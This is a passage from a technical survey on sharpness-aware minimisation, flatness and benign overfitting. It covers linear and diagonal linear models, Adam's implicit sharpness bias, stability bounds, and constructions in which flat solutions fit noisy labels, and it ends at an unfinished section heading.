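Changing the step size or the scaling of the gradient, the two most common ways to modify an optimiser, has less effect on this data than sharpness-aware minimisation. In the heatmap experiments, larger steps helped plain gradient descent only a little, and lowering the step size to 0.001 left the pattern much the same.

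Adam initially behaves much like sign descent, which can hurt it on patch data with normal noise. With n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ν = 1, a flip rate of 10% and ‖μ‖ = 5, a filter's response to the signal after one step of gradient descent is about 0.14 times its typical response to new noise. If the whole signal sits in one of the million coordinates, sign descent gives that coordinate no more weight than the others, and the ratio falls to 0.005. To overcome this, the signal would have to be about as long as a noise vector, whose length here is about 1,000. If the signal is spread evenly over all coordinates, the ratio is 0.11, close to gradient descent's 0.14.

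This estimate covers only the first step and assumes dense noise. Rotating the inputs changes the results of sign descent but not those of gradient descent or SAM, so no single signal length marks the boundary for sign descent on patch data.

### A stability bound that does not separate SAM from gradient descent

A different kind of theory bounds the gap between test and training loss by asking how much the trained weights change when one training example is removed. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, apply this stability argument to SAM. Their network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and they assume that weights with a training loss of at most ε exist within a distance g(ε) of the starting point. If the network is wide enough, T steps of full-batch SAM give an expected gap of order

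g(ε)²/n + 1/T

when ε is at most 1/T. For data that a linear rule separates with a fixed margin, g grows only like log(1/ε), and with T proportional to n the gap shrinks like 1/n up to logarithms. Unlike the bound of Foret and colleagues, this one does not grow with the number of weights.

The theorem holds for any radius between zero and the smaller of 1/(ηT²) and g(ε)/T, where g(ε) is the distance to the fit. With η = 0.1, the first limit is 0.00001 for 1,000 steps and 0.0000001 for 10,000 steps. In the worked example for the patch network, a radius of 0.00001 would lower a filter's response by 0.001, far too little to switch off a filter with a response of 0.03. The permitted radius shrinks as the number of steps grows, so for long runs the theorem covers a rule that is almost indistinguishable from gradient descent.

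The radius can also be zero, which makes SAM identical to gradient descent. The proof shows why a larger radius cannot improve the bound. The change in the weights after t steps is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on the losses during training and also appears for gradient descent. The second is proportional to ηρt, so it grows with the radius. The result therefore shows that a very small uphill move does little harm to stability. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain why SAM often outperforms gradient descent.

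The bound is also loose at ordinary sizes. If a linear rule separates inputs of length 1 with margin 0.1, and n = T = 1,000, then g is about 138 and the first term is about 19 before constants. A network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69. The width condition would require at least 370 billion neurons.

Wrong labels are a more basic obstacle. When the test labels are equally noisy, a network that fits the wrong training labels has a test error at least δ above its training error, so a bound on this gap that shrinks to zero cannot apply. If the assumptions hold for such data at all, g² must grow at least in proportion to n, because the weights must move further from their initial values to fit more wrong labels.

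## Sharpness-aware minimisation in linear and diagonal linear models

On patch data, the uphill step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) helps by switching off ReLU filters. A linear model has no such filters, and in linear regression every perfect fit is equally flat. If SAM reaches a perfect fit in linear regression, it is the same one that gradient descent reaches. SAM and gradient descent behave differently once the model computes each linear weight from several trainable ones, because perfect fits then vary in sharpness.

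### Why sharpness cannot choose in linear regression

Let the loss be ½‖Xw − y‖², where the rows of X are the training inputs and y holds the labels. Its Hessian is XᵀX, which doesn't depend on the weights or the labels. In the earlier example with one input (2, 1) and label 5, the perfect fits (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) make very different predictions for a new input, but the loss rises by at most 0.025 within a radius of ρ = 0.1 around each of them.

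A few lines show where SAM ends up:

1. At weights w, the gradient is g = Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. SAM moves uphill to w + cg, where c = ρ/‖g‖. The gradient there is g + cXᵀXg, which is also a weighted sum of the training inputs.
3. If SAM starts at zero, its weights therefore always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs.
4. As with gradient descent, the only perfect fit of this form is the minimum-norm interpolator.

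This fit is therefore harmless with SAM under the same condition on the data's effective ranks. The argument also holds for small batches and any radius.

SAM may still not reach a perfect fit. In the example, with η = ρ = 0.1, the first SAM step leads to (1.045, 0.522) and the first gradient descent step to (1, 0.5), both on the line from the origin to (2, 1). But SAM's uphill move has the same length however small the gradient is, so SAM ends up alternating between two points on this line, each 0.033 from (2, 1), which give predictions of 4.93 and 5.07 instead of 5. Gradually shrinking the step size or the radius removes this oscillation. So does an uphill move of ρg, without the division by ‖g‖, if η and ρ are small enough. Much of the theory uses this unnormalised version.

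Moon, Si and Yun (2026) prove in *Minor First, Major Last* that when SAM trains a linear classifier with infinitely small steps and the logistic loss, the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, as they do under gradient descent. This holds for almost every linearly separable data set, any radius and any starting point.

### Before the model interpolates

SAM and gradient descent do differ before they reach a perfect fit. *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Behdin and Mazumder, 2023) calculates the error after every step for both gradient descent and SAM with an unnormalised uphill move. The formulas cover linear regression, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer as long as no filter switches on or off.

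Along a direction in which XᵀX has eigenvalue h, each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining distance to the perfect fit by 1 − ηh. Each SAM step multiplies it by 1 − ηh(1 + ρh), so SAM acts like gradient descent with a larger step. If q is the fraction of the distance left after some number of steps, the expected squared error along this direction is

S·q² + σ²(1 − q)²

where S is the squared size of the signal and σ² the noise variance. The term with S is the bias, which comes from signal not yet learned. The other term is the variance, which comes from noise already fitted. SAM has a smaller q at every step, and therefore a lower bias and a higher variance.

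The table gives the error in units of σ² for h = 1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 1.

| Steps | Strong signal (S = 4σ²): gradient descent | Strong signal: SAM | Weak signal (S = σ²/4): gradient descent | Weak signal: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 2.60 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

When the signal is strong, SAM has the lower error for ten steps and then falls behind. When the noise is strong, it falls behind after one step. Behdin and Mazumder prove that SAM has the lower error if the signal is at least as strong as the noise, the eigenvalues are close together and training is short enough. For the strong signal in the table, their guarantee covers the first four steps.

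When the eigenvalues are all equal, SAM follows the same path as gradient descent with a larger step size. When they differ, SAM speeds up learning most in the strong directions, which have the largest eigenvalues. With ρ = 1 and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, gradient descent learns the strong direction 100 times as fast as the weak one, and SAM about 198 times as fast. If the signal lies in the strong directions, a SAM run that stops early should therefore pick up less noise from the weak ones.

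These results cannot show where overfitting stops being benign, because Behdin and Mazumder measure error at the training inputs, against the noise-free labels. By that measure, every interpolating model has an error of σ², however well it predicts on new inputs.

Their experiments with image classifiers also suggest the opposite about noise, since SAM's lead over ordinary training grew when some training labels were wrong. They attribute this to directions in which the loss curves downwards. Along a direction with curvature −h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 + ηh, while SAM moves towards the solution if ρ is larger than 1/h. They prove this for kernel regression with a similarity measure that allows negative curvature. The objective there can fall without limit, unlike an ordinary squared error, so the result is at best an analogy for a deep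 network.

Because of the trade-off between bias and variance, it may help to start with a large radius and reduce it during training. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 86.8% accuracy after 50 epochs, compared with 81.4% for SAM at its best fixed radius. After 200 epochs the two were almost equal, at 96.4% and 96.3%.

### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network makes linear predictions βᵀx, but it computes each entry of β from two trainable weights:

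β = w₊² − w₋²

where the squares apply to each entry separately. The network can represent exactly the same functions as a linear model. Its loss surface is different, because the same change to a weight has a larger effect on the output if the weight is already large.

With the loss ¼(prediction − label)², averaged over the examples, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is

2 · Σⱼ mⱼ(w₊,ⱼ² + w₋,ⱼ²)

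where mⱼ is the mean square of feature j in the training data. For a given β, this is smallest when one weight of each pair is zero, and it then equals 2Σⱼ mⱼ|βⱼ|. If all features have the same mean square, the flattest perfect fit by this measure is therefore the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

For the input (2, 1) with label 5, the trace is 18 at β = (2, 1), 20 at (2.5, 0) and 10 at (0, 5). The flattest of these fits, (0, 5), has the largest ℓ1 norm, because the first feature has four times the mean square of the second. Sharpness now differs between the fits, but which one is flattest depends on the units of the features.

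Gradient descent has its own bias in this network. Suppose every weight starts at α and the steps are very small. Let Gⱼ be the average, over the examples, of feature j times the residual (prediction minus label). Then w₊,ⱼ changes at the rate −Gⱼw₊,ⱼ and w₋,ⱼ at the rate +Gⱼw₋,ⱼ. One grows by the same factor as the other shrinks, so their product stays at α².

Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2020 that, if training reaches a perfect fit, the starting scale α determines which one it reaches. In the example, α = 1 gives β = (2.04, 0.92), close to the minimum-ℓ2 fit (2, 1). With α = 0.1 the result is (2.42, 0.16), and with α = 0.01 it is (2.49, 0.02), close to the minimum-ℓ1 fit (2.5, 0). Small weights grow exponentially, so when α is small, the fastest-growing weights fit the label while the others are still negligible.

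### Perturbing per example or per batch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that SAM ends where gradient descent would have ended from a smaller start. They use the unnormalised uphill move and very small steps, assume that training reaches a perfect fit, and ignore terms of order ρ². The mechanism is short:

1. The uphill move changes w₊,ⱼ to w₊,ⱼ(1 + ρGⱼ) and w₋,ⱼ to w₋,ⱼ(1 − ρGⱼ).
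2. At that point the two weights change at the rates −Gⱼ(1 + ρGⱼ)w₊,ⱼ and +Gⱼ(1 − ρGⱼ)w₋,ⱼ.
3. The terms in Gⱼ still cancel in the product. The extra term −ρGⱼ² has the same sign for both weights, so SAM shrinks both.
4. By the end of training, the effective starting value for feature j is α · exp(−ρ · total), where the total is Gⱼ² summed over training time.

Foret and colleagues had already found that SAM works better when it computes the uphill move from a few examples than from the whole training set, and the diagonal network gives a reason. In the whole-set version, Gⱼ averages the contributions of all examples first, so the shrinkage depends on the square of their average. If each example has its own uphill move, the shrinkage depends on the average of the squares. For two examples that contribute +3 and −1, the square of the average is 1 and the average of the squares is 5. With n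 examples whose contributions have random signs, the per-example effect is about n times as large as the whole-set effect. If per-example perturbation with n = 20 shrinks the effective start to 5% of α, whole-set perturbation with the same radius and the same losses along the way shrinks it only to about 86%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed this in simulations of sparse regression without label noise. Per-example SAM had a clearly lower test loss than gradient descent, while whole-set SAM was only marginally better, even with its best radius from a grid search. A larger radius therefore does not make up for the averaging.

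In plain linear regression, per-example perturbation changes only the speed of convergence. Behdin and Mazumder consider standard normal inputs with p features and one new example per step. On average, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η − ηρ(p + 2), compared with 1 − η − ηρ for a perturbation based on the average loss. With p = 1,000 and η = ρ = 0.01, these factors are 0.89 and 0.99.

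The extra shrinkage is also related to sharpness. For small α, gradient descent approximately minimises the sum of |βⱼ| · ln(1/α²). SAM's smaller effective values of α add a penalty proportional to Σⱼ mⱼ|βⱼ| if the residuals of the different examples are of similar size. This penalty is the trace of the Hessian up to a constant, which agrees with the more general result of Wen, Ma and Li that SAM drifts towards a small trace when it uses one example per step.

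The proof requires only that the network ends up fitting the labels, which need not be correct. With noisy labels and features of similar size, SAM would therefore move the solution towards the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator, whose excess risk falls only logarithmically. A network with a moderate α may do better than either extreme, as Donhauser and colleagues found for norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2. The simulations used exact labels, so they do not show whether either prediction holds with noisy labels.

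On image networks, the size of the group behind each uphill move mattered in the same way. With groups of 128 examples, SAM clearly lowered the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Whole-set perturbations and random ones barely helped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two other explanations:

- A single uphill step might find the worst nearby point more accurately for a small group. It does, but ten uphill steps instead of one did not noticeably improve the test error.
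- Small groups might improve the effect of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using statistics of the batch. Networks with group normalisation, which does not use the batch, gained just as clearly from small groups.

The diagonal model explains the timing of SAM's benefit less well. In this model, SAM shrinks the effective initialisation in proportion to the loss summed over the run, so it should help most in the early epochs, when the loss is high. On CIFAR-100, however, a network that switched from SAM to ordinary training within the first 70% of epochs did no better than one that never used SAM. Switching to SAM only near the end brought a significant gain. The patch-network theorem also fits these results poorly, because it requires SAM to come first.

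### Weak features first

The shrinkage in step 3 is proportional to the square of a feature's size, so SAM holds back large features more than small ones. Moon and colleagues show how strong this effect can become in classification, where normalising the uphill move increases it.

Their network has two layers of d weights, and β is the entrywise product of the layers. Their main analysis uses a single training example with label +1 and input μ, whose entries are all positive. Both layers start with every weight equal to α. Under SAM, βⱼ then grows at the rate

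2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/N)

where N is the length of the gradient of the network's score with respect to its weights. (The formula measures time on a rescaled clock, which does not affect the path.) Gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, so its strongest feature always grows fastest. Under SAM, the fastest-growing feature is the one closest in size to N/(2ρ). While the weights and N are small, that is a weak feature, and strong features may even shrink.

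For μ = (1, 2) and ρ = 1, the growth rates at the start of training would be 2 and 4 under gradient descent.

| Starting value α | Weak feature | Strong feature | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −6.1 | Both shrink to zero |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 | The weak feature leads, then the strong one overtakes it |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | The strong feature leads from the start |

In the first row, SAM never fits its only training example. In the other two rows, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin under the ℓ1 norm, as they do under gradient descent. Moon and colleagues prove this limit for almost every separable data set, provided that the loss goes to zero and the direction of β converges.

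Comparing only the limits therefore misses the difference between the optimisers. During training, a weak feature can have more than ten times the weight of the strongest one, and stopping then gives a very different classifier. Moon and colleagues observed the same order of learning with several training examples, deeper diagonal networks and finite steps. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, SAM put more emphasis on background pixels than gradient descent did.

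Changing how SAM measures the uphill move can also change the limit. If the move shifts every weight by the full radius ρ, the two-layer network loses the features whose weights start below ρ. The classifier ends up using the strongest remaining feature, which may not be the strongest overall.

Whether an early preference for weak features helps depends on where the signal is. This preference fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that SAM favours slowly learned features. However, the training examples in the proofs have correct labels, so the theorems do not cover the possibility that a noisy label makes a weak feature look useful.

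### Adam's own form of sharpness

Adam also reduces a kind of sharpness, without an uphill move. Earlier work had shown that when fresh mean-zero noise perturbs the labels at every step, SGD that has reached the surface of perfect fits drifts along it towards a small trace of the Hessian. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove that Adam, in the same setting, instead drifts towards a small sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries.

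The square roots come from Adam's denominator:

1. Near a perfect fit, label noise produces gradient noise whose variance in weight j is proportional to Hⱼⱼ, the j-th diagonal entry of the Hessian.
2. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, which is now proportional to √Hⱼⱼ.
3. The noise pushes the weights towards lower curvature, and the push from each Hⱼⱼ is now divided by √Hⱼⱼ.
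4. The gradient of Hⱼⱼ divided by √Hⱼⱼ is twice the gradient of √Hⱼⱼ, so Adam in effect lowers the sum of the square roots.

In a diagonal network whose features are all +1 or −1, Hⱼⱼ is proportional to the square of the weight. SGD therefore favours a small Σ|βⱼ|, and Adam favours a small Σ√|βⱼ|, which is a stronger preference for sparsity. For example, a vector with one nonzero entry of 4 and a vector with four entries of 1 both have Σ|βⱼ| = 4, but Σ√|βⱼ| is 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

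Li and colleagues tested this with 10,000 features, of which 50 mattered. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 training examples, whereas SGD's fell gradually with more examples. They also varied the power to which Adam raises the gradient size before dividing by it. Even a small positive power produced the sudden drop, which suggests that the division causes it.

The same bias hurt Adam in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices and the true matrix has low rank, meaning it is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. A small trace of the Hessian roughly corresponds to a small sum of singular values, which favours low rank. In experiments with two and five layers, Adam reached solutions with a smaller sum of square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries than SGD, but with a larger trace and higher test error. A likely reason is that rotating the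 matrix leaves its rank unchanged but changes the diagonal entries on which Adam's measure depends.

The theorem holds for small learning rates and a denominator that adapts very slowly, and it does not include weight decay. It also assumes fresh label noise, whereas the noise in benign overfitting is fixed. Fresh noise averages out, so the perfect fits in these experiments reproduce the correct labels. When the wrong labels are fixed, every perfect fit reproduces the errors, and the sparsest one may not resemble the true signal.

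### A sharpness term for comparing feature sets

In plain linear regression, sharpness cannot rank fits that use the same features, but it can still help to compare different sets of features. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, build on a Bayesian score for interpolating models, the interpolating information criterion. The score measures how probable the training labels are when one averages over all possible weights, with small weights counted as more likely in advance. Lower values are better. For the minimum-ℓ2 fit ŵ it equals

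log‖ŵ‖² + (1/n) · log det(XXᵀ) − log n

Hu and Hodgkinson call the determinant term sharpness. The determinant is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian XᵀX, so the term averages their logarithms and reflects every curvature, whereas SAM's radius responds mainly to the largest. Rescaling all the inputs by the same factor changes the trace and the largest eigenvalue but not the criterion. If every input doubles, ŵ halves, and the changes in the two terms cancel.

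The criterion is lowest when the features vary most along the directions in which the labels do. For two training examples with perpendicular inputs and labels 2 and 1, leaving out log n, which is the same in every case, the criterion is 1.39 if the inputs have squared lengths 4 and 1, 1.61 if both have squared length 1, and 2.14 if the squared lengths are 1 and 4.

The ℓ1 version also has a volume term, which measures how far the weights can move without changing the training predictions or raising the ℓ1 norm much. As the number of features grows, the norm term falls for every norm studied. In the experiments, the sharpness term rose for the minimum-ℓ2 and minimum-ℓ3 fits but fell for the minimum-ℓ1 fits.

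Hu and Hodgkinson computed the criterion for random cosine and sine features of eight data sets, varying the number of features beyond the point of interpolation. Its rank correlation with test error was between 0.79 and 1.00. If test error falls as features are added, the number of features would rank the models just as well, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Polynomial features give a more informative comparison, because those models predicted poorly and the criterion moved with their test error instead of continuing to fall as features were added.

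For the ℓ2 fits, sharpness alone would have been misleading on the temperature data set examined most closely. The larger feature sets were sharper but had better scores because their weights were much smaller. For norms with p above 2, the criterion exists only up to d = np/(p − 2) features, which is 3n for p = 3, so it does not apply to ℓ3 fits in the very high dimensions where the proofs of benign overfitting hold.

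## Whether flat solutions can fit noisy labels

The flatness argument for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) holds only if, among weights that fit the training data, flat solutions predict better than sharp ones. This can be tested in small ReLU networks but not in plain linear regression, where all perfect fits are equally flat. In ReLU networks, the answer depends on the loss and the input dimension. With one input variable and squared loss, no flat solution fits noisy labels, but with the logistic loss or in high dimension, flat solutions can fit them and predict badly.

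### When gradient descent can stay at a minimum

Close to a minimum, the loss is nearly quadratic. As in linear regression, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh. The displacement does not grow if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires h ≤ 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At h = 15, each step multiplies the displacement by −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but still converge to it. At h = 25, the factor is −1.5, and weights that start 0.001 from the minimum are 0.058 away after ten steps.

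A minimum is linearly stable if weights that start near it stay near it under the linearised dynamics of gradient descent. This holds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η, where η is the step size, so a larger step size restricts gradient descent to flatter minima. (Sun and Lin's bound uses a different kind of stability, which measures how much one training example affects the result.) In practice the largest eigenvalue often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability.

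### One input and squared loss

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this limit to regression with a single numerical input x. The network has one hidden layer of any width, and its output is piecewise linear in x. In the paper's key example, n inputs are equally spaced between −1 and 1, and the true function is zero, so the labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ.

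A function that bends a lot needs a sharp solution. A neuron that adds a bend of size a has an input weight and an output weight whose product is a. A small change in either weight moves the output at every training point beyond the bend. The combined sensitivity is lowest when the two weights are balanced, and even then it is proportional to |a|. For any network that fits all the labels, this gives

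largest eigenvalue ≥ 1 + 2 · (weighted sum of the sizes of all bends)

The weight of a bend is about 0.14 in the middle of the interval and falls to zero at its ends.

A network that fits noisy labels exactly must bend sharply at many points. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so the fit has slopes of order σn. Its slope also has to change at nearly all of the n points, so the total bending is of order σn². For σ = 1 and 100 examples, joining the labels with straight lines gives a largest eigenvalue of at least about 700, so the step size η can be at most 0.003. With 1,000 examples, the eigenvalue is at least about 71,000 and the step size at most 0.00003. Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every perfect fit in this example has sharpness of order n² or more, however wide the network is. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at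 a perfect fit unless η is of order 1/n² or smaller.

If a stable solution fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared error away from the ends of the interval shrinks like n^(−4/5), up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. Wide networks that behave like linear models with fixed features can't do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. In the experiments, larger steps produced smoother functions with fewer bends, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate step size. With very large steps, the learned function can't bend enough to follow the true one.

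The network predicts well, but this is not benign overfitting because the network never fits the noise. Premise 1 of the flatness argument compares flat fits with sharp ones, but this data set has no flat fits at ordinary step sizes. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches a stable solution with low training error, although gradient descent did so in the experiments.

### Confident networks under the logistic loss

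The result depends on the squared loss, whose second derivative with respect to the output is constant. Under the logistic loss, an example's curvature shrinks with its loss, to about e^(−M) at a large margin M, so an example that the network classifies very confidently adds almost no curvature.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, use this to build flat solutions that fit any labels. They again take equally spaced inputs, give each one an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, and join the points with nearly straight lines so that every margin equals M. The bending grows in proportion to n²M, while the loss derivatives shrink like e^(−M). The largest eigenvalue is then at most a constant times

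(n²M + 1)·e^(−M)

With 100 examples and ignoring the constant, this is about 4.5 at M = 10, 0.05 at M = 15 and 0.0004 at M = 20.

The output crosses zero halfway between neighbouring training inputs with opposite labels, so the network gives each new input the label of its nearest training point. This is the nearest-neighbour rule, so the overfitting is tempered. Raising M makes the solution arbitrarily flat without changing its predictions.

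If the network is uncertain on a good share of the training inputs, meaning its outputs there lie between −c and c, a flat solution still can't bend much between the outermost of these inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly as c grows, because the loss curvature at such an input can be as low as 0.20 for c = 1 and 0.045 for c = 3. It doesn't apply to a network that is confident on every training input.

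Qiao and Wang also prove that the gap between training and test loss vanishes if the outputs are bounded and the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n. The bad solutions don't meet this condition, because with a fixed share of wrong labels their weight vectors must have a length of order n√M or more. Weight decay penalises long weight vectors, so it directly discourages these solutions. In the experiments, with up to 400 examples, gradient descent with a constant step size didn't reach the bad solutions, especially with more examples, and flatness can't explain why.

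### Higher input dimensions

In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the loss is again squared error. Flatness still limits the sum of the neurons' sizes, but the sum now weights each neuron by about (1 − t)^(d+2), where t is the distance from the centre of the ball to the plane at which the neuron switches on.

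A neuron that switches on halfway to the edge, at t = 0.5, is active on a quarter of the inputs in one dimension and has a weight of 0.125. In ten dimensions it is active on about 4% of the inputs and has a weight of 0.00024, so the neuron can be about 500 times larger for the same sharpness. This is because the Hessian averages over all training examples, and a neuron that responds to few of them adds little to the average even if its parameters are large.

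High dimension also leaves room for many such neurons, because the number of non-overlapping caps that fit on the surface of the ball grows exponentially with d. Liang and colleagues place one neuron on each cap and switch different neurons on or off to produce a huge family of functions. All of these functions are flat enough to be stable, and telling them apart takes a very large sample.

They prove that the gap between training and test error still shrinks to zero as n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) but, in the worst case, no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At the second rate, reducing the gap tenfold takes at least 1,000 times as many examples when d = 5 and at least 10 billion times as many when d = 19. For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension d, so a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many examples.

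In any fixed dimension, flat networks with bounded outputs therefore cannot fit noisy labels once the sample is large enough, because a perfect fit would keep the generalisation gap at least as large as the noise variance. The required sample may be impractically large. In an experiment with 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions, gradient descent with step size η = 0.9 reached the edge of stability. Each neuron responded to at most 10% of the examples but kept large weights, a pattern Liang and colleagues call "neural shattering". The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, which suggests that the network had reproduced most of the noise. A run with a small step size and weight decay had an error of 0.055.

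Most proofs of benign overfitting need a high dimension, and it is there that flatness restricts the network least.

### Equally flat networks that predict differently

Wen et al. (2023) give the clearest examples in which flatness does not distinguish solutions that generalise well from those that do not. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, with no label noise. The paper uses squared-error loss and measures sharpness as the trace of the Hessian.

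At a perfect fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose each neuron has a bias weight, a constant that shifts the point at which it switches on, and that exactly one neuron responds to a given input. If its response is r, its output weight must be ±1/r, and the squared gradient length is

(d + 1)/r² + r²

This is smallest at r² = √(d + 1), where it equals 2√(d + 1). Wen and colleagues prove that no perfect fit can have a lower value. With d = 30 the smallest possible trace is therefore 22.3, and at least two very different networks attain it:

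- The general network has four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers. It is right on every input.
- The memorising network has one neuron per training example. Every input is a corner of a cube, and a plane can cut off any one corner, so each neuron responds to its own example only. The output is 0 on every input outside the training set.

The 100 examples that the memorising network fits are about one in ten million of the possible inputs in 30 dimensions. Yet the two networks are equally flat, because in both, only one neuron responds to each training example.

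Whether flatness and SAM help depends on small changes to the network. Wen and colleagues used SAM to train four versions of a network with a hidden ReLU layer on 100 examples in 30 dimensions, with one example per step.

| Network | Do all the flattest fits predict well? | Result of training with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No bias weights | Yes, with somewhat more than d examples | Perfect prediction |
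| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for a suitably complete training set | Good prediction |
| Bias weights | No | Flatter than gradient descent with weight decay, but much worse prediction |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Almost perfect prediction |

Without bias weights, the plane at which a neuron switches on must pass through the origin, so it responds to about half of all inputs and can't isolate one corner. The flattest fits then have small weights, and their error shrinks like d/n, up to logarithmic factors. With simplified batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's response by its typical size over the training set, the four largest neurons SAM found matched the four sign combinations almost exactly.

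In the network with bias weights, SAM's test performance deteriorated after 4,000 epochs, although its solution stayed flatter than gradient descent's. With layer normalisation, which divides the hidden responses to each input by their length, SAM generalises well, even though some of the flattest networks still memorise the training data. SAM must therefore help here through something other than low sharpness, as it does in the patch network, where it switches off filters that respond to noise.

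These experiments have no wrong labels, but the trace formula also applies when some labels are wrong. The memorising network fits any labels with the same trace of 22.3. The general network can also fit wrong labels if it gains one extra neuron for each mislabelled example, with an output that outweighs the shared neuron's. It still classifies every input outside the training set correctly, so its overfitting is benign. But two neurons respond to each mislabelled example, which raises the trace by a factor of 1 + 2δ, where δ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10% the trace is 26.7, so the memorising network is flatter by this measure even though it does not generalise.

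### Rescaling the weights

An older objection to the flatness argument is that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the function, as it does for the product model a·b at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). In a ReLU network, multiplying every neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to the general network raises its trace from 22.3 to about 1,114. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) made this argument and concluded that sharp solutions can predict well.

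Qiao and Wang point out that rescaling can make a flat solution arbitrarily sharp but can't make a sharp one arbitrarily flat, because sharpness is lowest when the two layers are balanced. The rescaling objection therefore shows that a sharp solution may generalise well, but showing that a flat solution may generalise badly requires constructions like the ones above.

The usual reply is to scale each weight's perturbation by the weight's size, as adaptive sharpness does. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, describe how adaptive SAM (ASAM) applies this to the uphill move. In the product model, with a radius of 0.05:

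- From (1, 1), SAM moves both weights by about 0.035, and the product rises to 1.07.
- From (10, 0.1), SAM moves almost only the small weight. It becomes 0.15, and the product rises to 1.5.
- ASAM changes every weight by about 3.5% in both cases, so the product rises to 1.07 from either start.

*Monge SAM* (2025) proposes another version of SAM that doesn't depend on the parameterisation, deriving the perturbation from the geometry of the loss surface. Its effective radius is never larger than SAM's, which makes it less likely to settle at a saddle point or a maximum. SAM with a large radius can settle there because it can move towards points from which the loss curves downwards, while gradient descent moves away from them.

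Scale-invariant measures of sharpness avoid the rescaling objection, but they still don't distinguish the network that generalises from the one that memorises. Both networks are already at their flattest scaling, where they are equally sharp.

### A convex problem where flat solutions fail

The bad flat solutions so far rely on ReLU neurons that respond to few inputs. Schliserman and colleagues show that flatness can also mislead when the loss is smooth and convex, with no separate valleys. In their example, each training example is a random list of zeros and ones that selects some of the weights. Its loss is

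½ · max(0, ℓ − R)²

where ℓ is the length of the selected part of the weight vector, together with one extra weight that every example selects. R is the radius of the region around zero in which the loss is exactly 0.

Let R = 0.5, with 20 examples and 2²⁰ (about a million) weights that examples can select. The chance that no training example selects some weight is about 63%. Two perfect fits then differ sharply:

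- Setting the unselected weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives zero training loss, and the loss stays zero after any move of up to 0.5. But half of all new examples select this weight, and each of them has a loss of 0.125.
- Setting the extra weight to 0.5 and the rest to 0 gives zero loss on every example, seen or new. This fit lies on the edge of the flat region, so moving further out raises the loss at once.

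The flat solution is bad and the sharp one is perfect. Zero weights are both flat and perfect, so flatness isn't always misleading, but it can't be used to identify the right solution.

Schliserman and colleagues then study which minima sharpness-aware algorithms reach. An idealised version of SAM, which moves to the exact point of highest loss within its radius, can reach a flat minimum whose error on new data stays above a constant. This can happen when the step size is constant and the radius exceeds R by about 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. With 10,000 steps, the excess is about 0.01. SAM itself can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and with R = 0 it can have a constant error. Ordinary gradient descent has an error of order 1/n throughout this class of problems.

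These are worst-case results. The construction for the algorithms needs 2ⁿ·T weights for n examples and T steps, which is about a billion for 20 examples and 1,000 steps. A single solution also has zero loss on every example, so there is no label noise. The results rule out a general guarantee for SAM but don't show that it usually does worse.

### What linear stability implies for SAM

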